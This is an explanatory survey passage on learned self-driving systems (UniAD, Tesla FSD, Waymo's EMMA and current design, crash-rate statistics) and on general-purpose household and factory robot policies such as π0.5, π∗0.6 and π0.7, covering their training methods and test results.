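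UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best reached 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the car's movement along it. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused those crashes. The best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered at the vehicle.

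Choosing the best of sixteen after the test slightly inflates the winner's score, but the runner-up scored 41.0, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. However, the result applies to a model from 2023. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model that predicts future observations along with its actions, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Look also shows, as Wayve's early tests did, that matching recorded human driving more closely does not guarantee better driving. The textbook planner closest to the human drivers on nuScenes scored only 34.9 in the simulator, below the winner, which had a larger error on nuScenes.

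### Tesla replaces its planning code

Tesla used end-to-end training for version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system in customers' cars that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) reported that customers began receiving the software in January 2024.

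Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this as replacing the entire driving system, but the release notes cover only city streets. Hand-written commands controlled highway driving until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla had preferred modules because they were easier to debug. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has explained the change by saying that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, a programmer would have to decide how long the car should wait, how far it may cross the centre line, and how much these answers should change if a cyclist is approaching or traffic is building up behind. Human drivers make such judgements constantly, and a network can learn from what they do.

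Developers usually start by training the policy to copy drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that they then commonly use reinforcement learning to improve it on rare and dangerous situations. These situations come from simulation and from the fleet, for example when a driver took over. The reward can favour wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer takeovers, so the policy does not have to repeat human mistakes.

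There is little public evidence of how much FSD improved. In January 2025 Fortune reported that, according to TeslaFSDtracker.com, a newer release drove 40 miles in cities per critical intervention, compared with 21 for an older one. That is nearly double, but a car that needs a critical intervention every 40 miles is still far from able to drive without a person.

### EMMA: driving as a language task

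In *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Waymo researchers tested a more radical design. They trained Google's Gemini model to drive by writing text, much as RT-2 had controlled a robot arm. The model receives images from cameras around the car, a route command such as "go straight", and the car's recent positions, and it outputs the car's future positions. Both sets of positions are written as plain numbers.

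In one example, the car is pulling away at about 4 metres per second. EMMA outputs 25 points for the car to follow over the next five seconds, one every fifth of a second. The first is 0.83 metres ahead and the last is 31.83 metres ahead, so the car should accelerate steadily. Other software converts the points into steering and acceleration. The recorded drive supplies the correct answer for training, so nobody has to label the data.

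The same model can list the objects in a scene or describe the lanes, depending on the question. Training on these tasks together improved the results on each. EMMA had the best planning results on nuScenes at the time, though Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve many of the scenes just by continuing the car's past movement.

Hwang and colleagues also trained EMMA to write an explanation before its path. It describes the scene, gives the positions of the objects that matter, describes what they are doing, and picks one of 12 decisions, such as "Keep speed, then brake." This training improved the planned paths. However, the trained model planned about as well when it wrote the path first, and in that case the explanation can't have caused the path. The researchers accept that EMMA's readable outputs may not always agree with its driving, so those outputs are an uncertain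 basis for checking a decision.

Several other limits kept EMMA off the road. It processed at most four video frames, so it could lose track of a pedestrian who had been hidden for a few seconds. It couldn't use laser or radar measurements, because models like Gemini learn from ordinary images, and far less laser and radar data exists. A closed-loop test would require simulated images from every camera, which take a lot of computation to produce. In one failure, it missed a distant oncoming vehicle in a single frame just as it planned to move left.

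It was also slow. A version with shorter outputs and no explanations ran three times a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 4.6 metres between outputs.

### Waymo's present design

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post of December 2025, describes a system that keeps EMMA's idea but no longer relies on it for fast reactions. It has three large parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, laser (lidar) and radar measurements over time. It quickly produces a list of objects and a set of learned features.
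- The driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the lanes beside it may be clear, but this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
- The world decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and proposes paths for the car.

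During training, errors pass back from the decoder into the other two parts, so this is end-to-end learning by the definition used here. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer", and the learned features pass that information on. The explicit objects let engineers check whether the encoder found every pedestrian, and they let the simulator build new scenes from a compact description instead of millions of pixels.

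The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce their output, a process called distillation. The smaller models run in the cars and have the same three-part structure.

A separate layer in the car then checks every proposed path. According to Waymo's 2026 account of its methods, this layer compares paths with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The check protects against bad planning by the decoder even when the encoder has detected a pedestrian correctly, which inspecting the objects cannot rule out. Waymo calls the check independent, but how independent it is remains less clear, because it is itself based on AI and receives signals from the world decoder. If the sensors or the encoder miss a pedestrian, the check might too.

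Waymo adapts the same underlying model for use outside the car, as a simulator and a "critic". The simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, and the critic detects poor driving in simulation and in records from the road. Together they provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. When the critic detects a mistake by a real car, Waymo generates a better response, adds it to the training data and tests the new version in simulation before release. This resembles DAgger, except that software proposes many of the corrections.

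### Is a pure end-to-end system enough?

Wayve and Tesla argue that learned driving systems can expand to new places more easily. A company that relies on detailed maps has to make and update one for every city, and hand-written rules struggle with the many kinds of rare events. A network that has learned general driving skills can, in principle, handle a junction it has never seen. Wayve says its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Both companies also expect simple designs to outperform complex ones as data and computing power grow, as happened with language models.

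Cost may be the strongest argument for relying on cameras alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo car costs roughly ten times as much as that in a comparable Tesla. If cameras are enough, a manufacturer can put the system in every car it sells, and each of those cars can supply more training data.

Waymo made the opposite case in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company argues that different types of sensor compensate for one another's weaknesses: cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures distances precisely, and radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. It treats maps as a kind of memory, which helps when visibility is poor and leaves more computing power for whatever has changed. It considers a single network from pixels to steering too hard to understand and verify. Srikanth Thirumalai,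 who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale.

Waymo also uses the term "false summit" for improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs the driver. The driver often takes over in the hardest moments, so the developers don't learn what the car would have done next. Only driving with nobody at the wheel exposes the system to the results of all its decisions.

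Waymo's experience gives this weight, because no other company discussed here has published a driverless record of similar size. The record shows that lidar, maps, a hybrid network and a separate check work well together, but not which of them Waymo could do without. The blog post includes no results from the pure end-to-end systems that Waymo tried. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest head start. Wayve and Tesla, however, have yet to show that their designs can match Waymo's record without supervision.

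The designs overlap more than one would expect from the argument. Dragomir Anguelov, a senior Waymo researcher, has said that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, which may still have several parts. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo's system without its sensor fusion encoder would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the company has written about an emergency reflex that could use other types of sensor. Understanding AI found no details of how the subsystem works, but its presence suggests that Wayve also sees a need for something faster or more reliable beside the main network. The remaining disagreement is about lidar, maps and how much of the system engineers should be able to inspect separately, and no one in it defends the hand-written planners of 2019.

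### What is on the road

The industry distinguishes levels of automation by who is responsible. At Level 2 the car may do all the steering and braking, but a person has to watch and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4 the system drives without a human, though only in certain areas or conditions.

Waymo runs a Level 4 taxi service. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Earlier that year they drove more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo. The cars can send remote staff a request for help interpreting an unusual situation, but the cars still drive themselves.

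Most Tesla owners who use FSD have FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system. The driver enters a destination and the car attempts the whole trip. Rivian has announced a similar product, as has Mercedes-Benz with NVIDIA. Tesla also began a camera-only robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the first cars carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat and that staff could watch and intervene remotely.

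Wayve and Uber began offering commercial taxi rides in London with Wayve's network on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Passengers who order an ordinary Uber may get an electric Ford with Wayve's system, and can switch to another car before it arrives. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports, whereas Wayve's 2019 tests used two kilometre-long routes. A trained driver sits behind the wheel on every trip.

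*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Britain has two legal routes for such a service. Uber and Wayve used the older one. Transport for London licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, like any minicab, so a licensed driver has to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and accept legal responsibility for the whole journey.

The other route is the Automated Passenger Services permit, which became available on 15 May 2026 under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme, which allows trials without a driver. By early September no operator in London had completed even its first stage. Popa says the reason for Wayve's drivers is legal rather than technical. The licence does require them, but the companies chose that licence, so the service provides no evidence yet on whether Wayve's system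 could drive alone.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. The table shows crashes per million miles to June 2026, whoever was at fault. The third row counts only crashes in which the measured vehicle's own airbags opened.

| Type of crash in Waymo's data | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
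| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in this vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's rate is based on only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone could easily have made Waymo's count lower or higher, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The true reduction is therefore probably still very large, between 85% and 99%.

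The benefit varied with the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. A careful driver can do less to prevent a rear-end crash when the other vehicle is behind.

To make the comparison fair, Waymo's analysts adjusted the human data. Waymo has to report every collision in which anyone claims an injury, but people don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the analysts raised the human rate to account for these. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The analysts also weighted the human data towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes.

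Other differences are harder to remove. The figures cover surface streets only, because Waymo had too few miles on freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also stress that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. That comparison is right for judging whether Waymo's service makes current streets safer, but it doesn't show that the system drives better than an alert person in a new car.

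Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that study's main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The pattern has therefore held as the distance grew almost fivefold.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they don't depend on police reports. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. When it compared Waymo only with human-driven cars built from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which suggests that newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

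Crash counts leave out some harm. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today (2026) points out that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report to the government, because no collision takes place.

### Crashes under supervision

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021. The rule covers driverless cars and Level 2 systems, and applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. This includes crashes in which the driver switched the system off, or overrode it, just before the impact.

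These reports are useful for finding individual cases but poor for calculating risk, because they don't include how far people drove with the system on and companies can withhold details. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, was reported as engaged. This does not mean that the system caused the crash. They also questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

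NHTSA investigates possible defects rather than measuring crash rates. The agency opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another a year later over reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

Tesla's safety reports compare the average distance between collisions with its system engaged to an average for US drivers. Tesla's figure measures the combined performance of the system and the person supervising it. Suppose the system alone would crash once every 20,000 miles, and attentive drivers prevent 99 out of 100 of those crashes. Together they would crash once every two million miles, so the reported figure would make the system look 100 times safer than it is. If drivers came to trust the system so much that they prevented only 90 out of 100, the crash rate would rise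 tenfold with no change in the software.

Waymo's crash rate comes from cars with no driver ready to take over, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly. Counting takeovers doesn't solve the problem, because drivers also take over out of caution, politeness or impatience, and many takeovers don't prevent a crash. A fair comparison would need both systems to drive unsupervised on the same kinds of road, with the same definition of a crash.

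### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are what people most want to compare, and they are too rare to measure quickly. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation set out the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose that fatal accidents happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of none in N miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rN).

If a fleet has driven N miles without a death, r is probably not large, because a high rate would have made that outcome unlikely. The usual standard is to rule out any rate that would have given less than a 5% chance of so clean a record:

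e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N.

Zero deaths in N miles therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/N. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. To show that it is at least as safe, a fleet would need

N = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to roughly 435 million miles.

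Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly at the first threshold, but that threshold requires a record with no deaths. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, saying it has too few miles for a reliable result. The national rate is also a poor comparison, since it includes highways and rural roads that Waymo's figures don't cover.

The same formula explains why the evidence on injuries is much stronger. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would have been enough to show Waymo was no worse.

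Simulation is an indirect way to study deaths sooner. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their system. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study tests the system on fatal crashes, but only ones that human drivers had caused, so it doesn't show whether the system would make deadly mistakes that a person wouldn't.

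Waymo also updates its software while the miles accumulate. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week needs well over a year to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's published crash rates combine all software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. A good average over several years can't rule out a dangerous fault in the latest update, so each release also has to pass tests in simulation and on closed courses.

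## From 2025: general-purpose robots in unfamiliar homes and in factories

π0 could fold laundry in 2024, but developers still tested most policies of its kind in surroundings much like those in the training data. A household robot has to work in kitchens that its developers have never visited, with different drawers, crockery and clutter. Physical Intelligence, the company that made π0, took up this problem in 2025, and then tried to make its robots fast and reliable enough to be worth using. Google DeepMind worked on similar problems and extended its models to humanoids.

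### Cleaning homes that were not in the training data

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a successor to π0 for robots with two arms, a wheeled base and an adjustable torso. They recorded about 400 hours of housework by such robots in about 100 homes, which is little compared with the 10,000 hours of demonstrations behind π0. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources:

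- demonstrations by lighter arms fixed to tables or stands, which the team could carry into a wider range of homes;
- demonstrations from laboratories, on many types of robot, of tasks that ranged from clearing a table to grinding coffee;
- labels for the steps within a task, such as "pick up pillow" within "clean the bedroom";
- captions, questions and object locations for images from the web.

In a second stage, the team added examples in which experts watched a trained robot and told it what to do at each step. The model learned to choose steps in a similar way.

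π0.5 also works in two steps. Given an observation o and an instruction ℓ, such as "put the dishes in the sink", the network first writes a subtask s, such as "pick up the plate". It then generates an action chunk a for that subtask, using flow matching as π0 did:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, s)

The last term does not contain ℓ, so the overall instruction affects the movement only through the subtask. This makes other robots' data easier to use. An arm bolted to a laboratory table can provide examples of picking up plates even if it has never cleaned a kitchen. Simple motor controllers follow the resulting targets, with no separate program to plan paths or detect collisions.

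The team tested the robots on four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting clothing in a laundry basket and making a bed. Most comparisons took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms, with ten trials per task. The robots also attempted the first three tasks in three real homes. None of these rooms appeared in the training data.

The scores include partial credit. With four dishes, the robot earned a point for each dish it picked up and another for each it put in the sink, so a robot that lifted all four and dropped them back on the counter would score 50%. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in the real homes and scored about as well there as in the mock rooms. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes, and in longer demonstrations the robots cleaned a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes.

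A narrower test is easier to interpret because it counted only complete successes. The robot had to take one named object from among five and put it in a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence reported that it succeeded in 83% of trials with kinds of object that were in the robot data, such as scissors and bowls, and in 94% with kinds that were not, such as a funnel and a pill bottle.

π0.5 still made mistakes that a person would find easy to avoid. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. When the robot's own arm blocked the camera's view of a spill, the policy could lose track of what it was supposed to wipe. It kept little memory of the past, which also limited tasks that involved several rooms.

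### Which training data made the difference

Black and colleagues tested how much variety helped by training versions on housework data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version received the same number of different examples, so the versions with more locations had less data from each. Average scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations performed about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

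That comparison suggests that working in an unfamiliar room no longer hurt the robots' performance much. The broader training was essential to this, since versions trained only on the housework data did much worse, even when that data came from the test rooms.

The team also removed one source of data at a time. The table gives success rates on the test with named objects.

| Training data (Physical Intelligence) | Kinds of object in the robot data | New kinds of object |
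| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns come from different sets of trials (only the first includes the sink), so comparisons within a column are more reliable than those between columns. Data from other robots mattered in both. Web data made a clear difference only for new kinds of object, probably because the web contains pictures and names of far more things than the robots handled.

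The results for the four household tasks were similar. Removing either source of data from other robots lowered scores significantly, and removing both lowered them further. Removing the web data had no statistically significant effect on overall performance, but with about 40 trials per version, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. In another experiment, scores were significantly lower when a model trained without web data chose the subtasks and the full π0.5 carried them out. Web data therefore seems to help a robot recognise things and choose what to do next more than it helps with the movements.

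When Black's team introduced π0, they could not say how much a robot's performance improved with data from other robots. These experiments provide much firmer evidence, at least for household tasks with simple grippers.

They also show that a model can benefit from training on subtask labels even if it doesn't generate subtasks while controlling the robot. A version that worked this way came second only to the full π0.5. The full model scored higher when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, did worst at choosing subtasks.

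### How a robot learns from its own attempts

π0.5 learned to move by copying people, which limits how good a robot can become. Its demonstrators were steering robots remotely, and a policy that copies them has no reason to work faster or make fewer mistakes than they did. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, set out a way for robots to improve through practice. They call it RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies" (RL is reinforcement learning).

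The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images and the instruction how well the task is going. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. If success is certain, the value V(o) is therefore minus the number of steps still needed, and a risk of failure lowers it further.

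The next step is to work out whether the robot's actions were better or worse than expected. The advantage of an action compares the value before it with the rewards and the value N steps later:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Suppose a robot is making espresso and the value function estimates that it needs 1,000 more steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second. One second later, the estimate is 900. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to the end, so the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50. If the robot had fumbled the coffee holder and the estimate had risen to 1,200, the advantage would be −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250.

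Software compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given these labels. When the robot is working, the input always includes "Advantage: positive", so the policy generates the better kind of action.

A simple case shows why this improves on plain copying. Suppose that half of the recorded attempts pick up a shirt by the collar and half by a sleeve. The collar grips get a positive label 80% of the time and the sleeve grips 20%. A policy that copied everything would choose the collar half the time. When its input says "positive", it should choose the collar with probability

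(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

The method makes good actions more common, but it cannot favour an untried grip. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots discover new solutions mainly through random variation in the policy and help from people.

Teleoperators provide that help by watching some of the attempts and taking over when the robot gets into trouble. Their corrections always receive a positive label. As in DAgger, the policy learns from these corrections how to recover from situations it causes. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but unsuitable for refining details such as speed, because a takeover interrupts the work and even experts correct inconsistently.

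More conventional reinforcement learning was harder to apply because many methods require the probability the policy assigns to an action, which a flow-matching model does not readily provide. The team tried two alternatives on the same recordings of T-shirt folding. Both had difficulty improving on the policy from before practice, and RECAP achieved by far the highest rate of successful folds per hour.

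### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist model for each task, starting from a model that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The tasks included making a double espresso with a commercial machine, assembling and labelling cardboard boxes, and folding many kinds of laundry. In the laundry task, they scored only button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

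The researchers measured throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which captures both speed and reliability. Practice more than doubled throughput on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with specialist models trained only on demonstrations of the task. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. On plain T-shirts and shorts, success was already near its maximum before practice, so most of the gain there was in speed.

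Three experiments show how much practice this took. Each had two rounds, with new training after each round.

| Task in Amin and colleagues | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% higher throughput |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice the throughput |
| One orange T-shirt, collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

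The last task tested whether practice could remove a particular fault. The shirt always started in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly. RECAP corrected the fault without new demonstrations or takeovers. With the boxes, throughput fell after the first round before it doubled.

Pretraining greatly reduced the number of attempts. QT-Opt, Google's earlier grasping system, had needed 580,000 grasps to learn one skill from scratch, while the box robots made 1,920 attempts. Robot time fell by less, because a box takes much longer than a grasp. If every attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed, the two rounds would have taken 320 robot hours, compared with about 800 for QT-Opt.

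The robots could also work for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. People still had to judge training attempts, correct the robots and put things back for the next try. A robot with a 90% success rate also needs somebody available to deal with its failures.

### π0.7: turning failures into training data

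Training and maintaining a separate specialist model for every task takes a lot of resources. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, replaced these specialists with one model that needs no further training for each task. Ai and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people and recordings from π∗0.6's practice. It matched the specialists on espresso, laundry and box tasks, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes.

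Like RECAP, π0.7 relies on labels. The team labeled its recordings for speed, quality and mistakes. A prompt might ask the robot to peel vegetables, with the subtask "pick up the peeler", a length of 8,000 steps, a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt sets a length that only the fastest 15% of recorded attempts achieved. With these labels, the model can learn what handling a peeler looks like from a clumsy recording without copying the clumsiness when the prompt asks for good work.

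Ai and colleagues tested this explanation on T-shirts and shorts. They trained eight new versions on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or on all of them, each with and without the labels. With labels, performance kept improving as they added data, even though the average quality fell. Without labels, more data could make the robot worse. This is good evidence that labels let the model use poor data, although it comes from one kind of task.

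Part of π0.7's performance still came from the specialists' practice with RECAP, although its users could skip that step. When the team trained π0.7 without any recordings of robots working autonomously, it did significantly worse on the tasks that the specialists had practised.

Prompts can also include pictures of the goal. A picture of the gripper in place shows where to grip the handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" does not specify. A separate image generator with 14 billion weights receives the current camera images and the subtask, and draws what the robot's cameras should show when the subtask is complete. This is a simple kind of world model. It started from BAGEL, an existing model for generating and editing images, so its training includes much more visual material than robots have recorded.

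A new set of goal pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre processors, while the policy itself needs 0.038 to 0.127 seconds on one, so the robot keeps moving while it waits. It requests new pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds. In training, the team included goal pictures in only a quarter of the examples, because they make the job much easier by leaving the model only to find a movement that connects two images. Some of these pictures came from the generator, so that the policy would also learn to work with imperfect ones.

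### New rooms, reversed habits and an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Across 14 scenarios, people gave it sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed significantly more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6, the model from which the specialists were developed.

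The score counts individual instructions, so a high score is easier to reach than it would be if only completed sequences counted. A robot that followed each instruction 90% of the time, with independent errors, would complete six in a row only 53% of the time.

The team also tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that went against the patterns in its training data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team told π0.7 to do the opposite. In another task, they told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had collected data only for the other direction. A policy can ignore instructions and still predict such recordings well, because the scene alone indicates what the robot will do. The same kind of shortcut made learned cars copy their own past motion. Earlier models struggled with the reversed tasks and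 π0.7 did much better, but it could reliably reverse the microwave task only with goal pictures.

One test had π0.7 fold laundry with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which the team had collected no laundry data. Most of its folding demonstrations came from a small, light two-armed robot, whereas the UR5e arms are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. Demonstrators using the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above with the UR5e, a method better suited to the larger arms.

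For comparison, the team recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e before. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, and the shirt started flat on the table.

| Folding a shirt with UR5e arms (Ai and colleagues) | Share of the task completed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten experienced teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
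| π0.7 with goal pictures | 85.6% | 80% |

(Thirty attempts that either succeed or fail cannot average exactly 80.6%, so the count or the method of averaging must differ slightly from the description.)

The near tie is impressive, but it does not show that the robot folds as well as a person. The teleoperators were using an awkward machine for the first time and would probably have improved with practice. They made only 30 attempts, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. π0.7 had also learned from UR5e recordings of other tasks, including putting a bag in a backpack, so only the combination of this robot and folding was new to it.

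That combination is still useful because demonstrations are easier to record on a light, cheap robot than on a heavy industrial one. If skills transfer, a company can collect most of its data on the light robot and use that data for the industrial one.

People can also teach π0.7 a longer task by talking it through the steps. The robot data contained no examples of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the robot could not do it when simply asked. It could when a person gave instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model to give these instructions instead of the person. On five new tasks, the robot performed about as well with this model as with live coaching, and nobody had to record new movements.

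Variety in the training data again mattered more than quantity. When the team removed the 20% of recordings with the most varied tasks, π0.7 became much worse at short new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less damage.

Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% on tasks in the training data but fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also say it is hard to establish which tasks are new. Nobody deliberately recorded a robot using an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and other relevant movements may be present under different labels. The researchers argue that recombining familiar skills is what they want a general model to do. That may be enough for a user, but the overlap with the training data makes the tests weaker evidence about tasks that have little in common with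 that data.

### Gemini Robotics and more varied bodies

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are the other main proprietary general-purpose policies covered here. Kadam and Parsa describe the first model as split between a large vision-language model in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot that produced the actions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) added reasoning in words between actions. A robot sorting laundry by colour, for instance, could write down which basket a red shirt belongs in before reaching for it. This resembles π0.5's subtasks, but the text can include reasons as well as the next step.

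The 1.5 model also transferred skills among three very different robots: ALOHA's pair of low-cost arms, two larger Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo. Google DeepMind credits a technique called Motion Transfer. Kadam and Parsa point out that the paper does not explain how the technique works, so other laboratories cannot easily repeat the transfer or check what made it possible.

Humanoids make it harder to share one model, because they have many more joints than a pair of arms. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, address this in LingBot-VLA 2.0, a model from the company Robbyant. They trained it on recordings from 20 types of robot, seven of them humanoids. Every movement becomes a list of 55 numbers, compared with 18 in π0:

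- 28 for the arm joints and the positions and orientations of the hands;
- 14 for grippers and fingers;
- 9 for the waist, head and movement of the base;
- 4 in reserve.

A robot without a waist or fingers leaves those places in the common format unused. The format lets robots with grippers and robots with five-fingered hands share examples of how to move an arm, though they still need different movements to hold a cup.

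Wu and colleagues report that their changes improved results on nine benchmark tasks for two-armed robots and two longer tasks for mobile ones. They also say there is still a substantial gap between laboratory benchmarks and real deployment. In their view, existing models support too few kinds of robot and too few joints, and they react to the current scene without anticipating how it will change.

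### Demonstrations, pilots and paid work

Published results for these general-purpose models come mainly from demonstrations and pilots rather than paid work. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, often on its developer's premises. A pilot tests whether the robot is useful in a customer's workplace. Paid work is a stricter test, because the customer has to find the robot's output worth its price.

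The 13-hour espresso run demonstrated endurance. The box-folding robots came closer to ordinary work, since a factory used their boxes for real packaging. Physical Intelligence has also tested its robots folding laundry in short-term rental properties in San Francisco and folding boxes in the back rooms of Dandelion Chocolate. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that the company was using these trials to develop practical applications. It did not yet sell the technology.

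According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. A test on real production lines is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but in regular production the robot would have to maintain its performance over many shifts and changes of parts.

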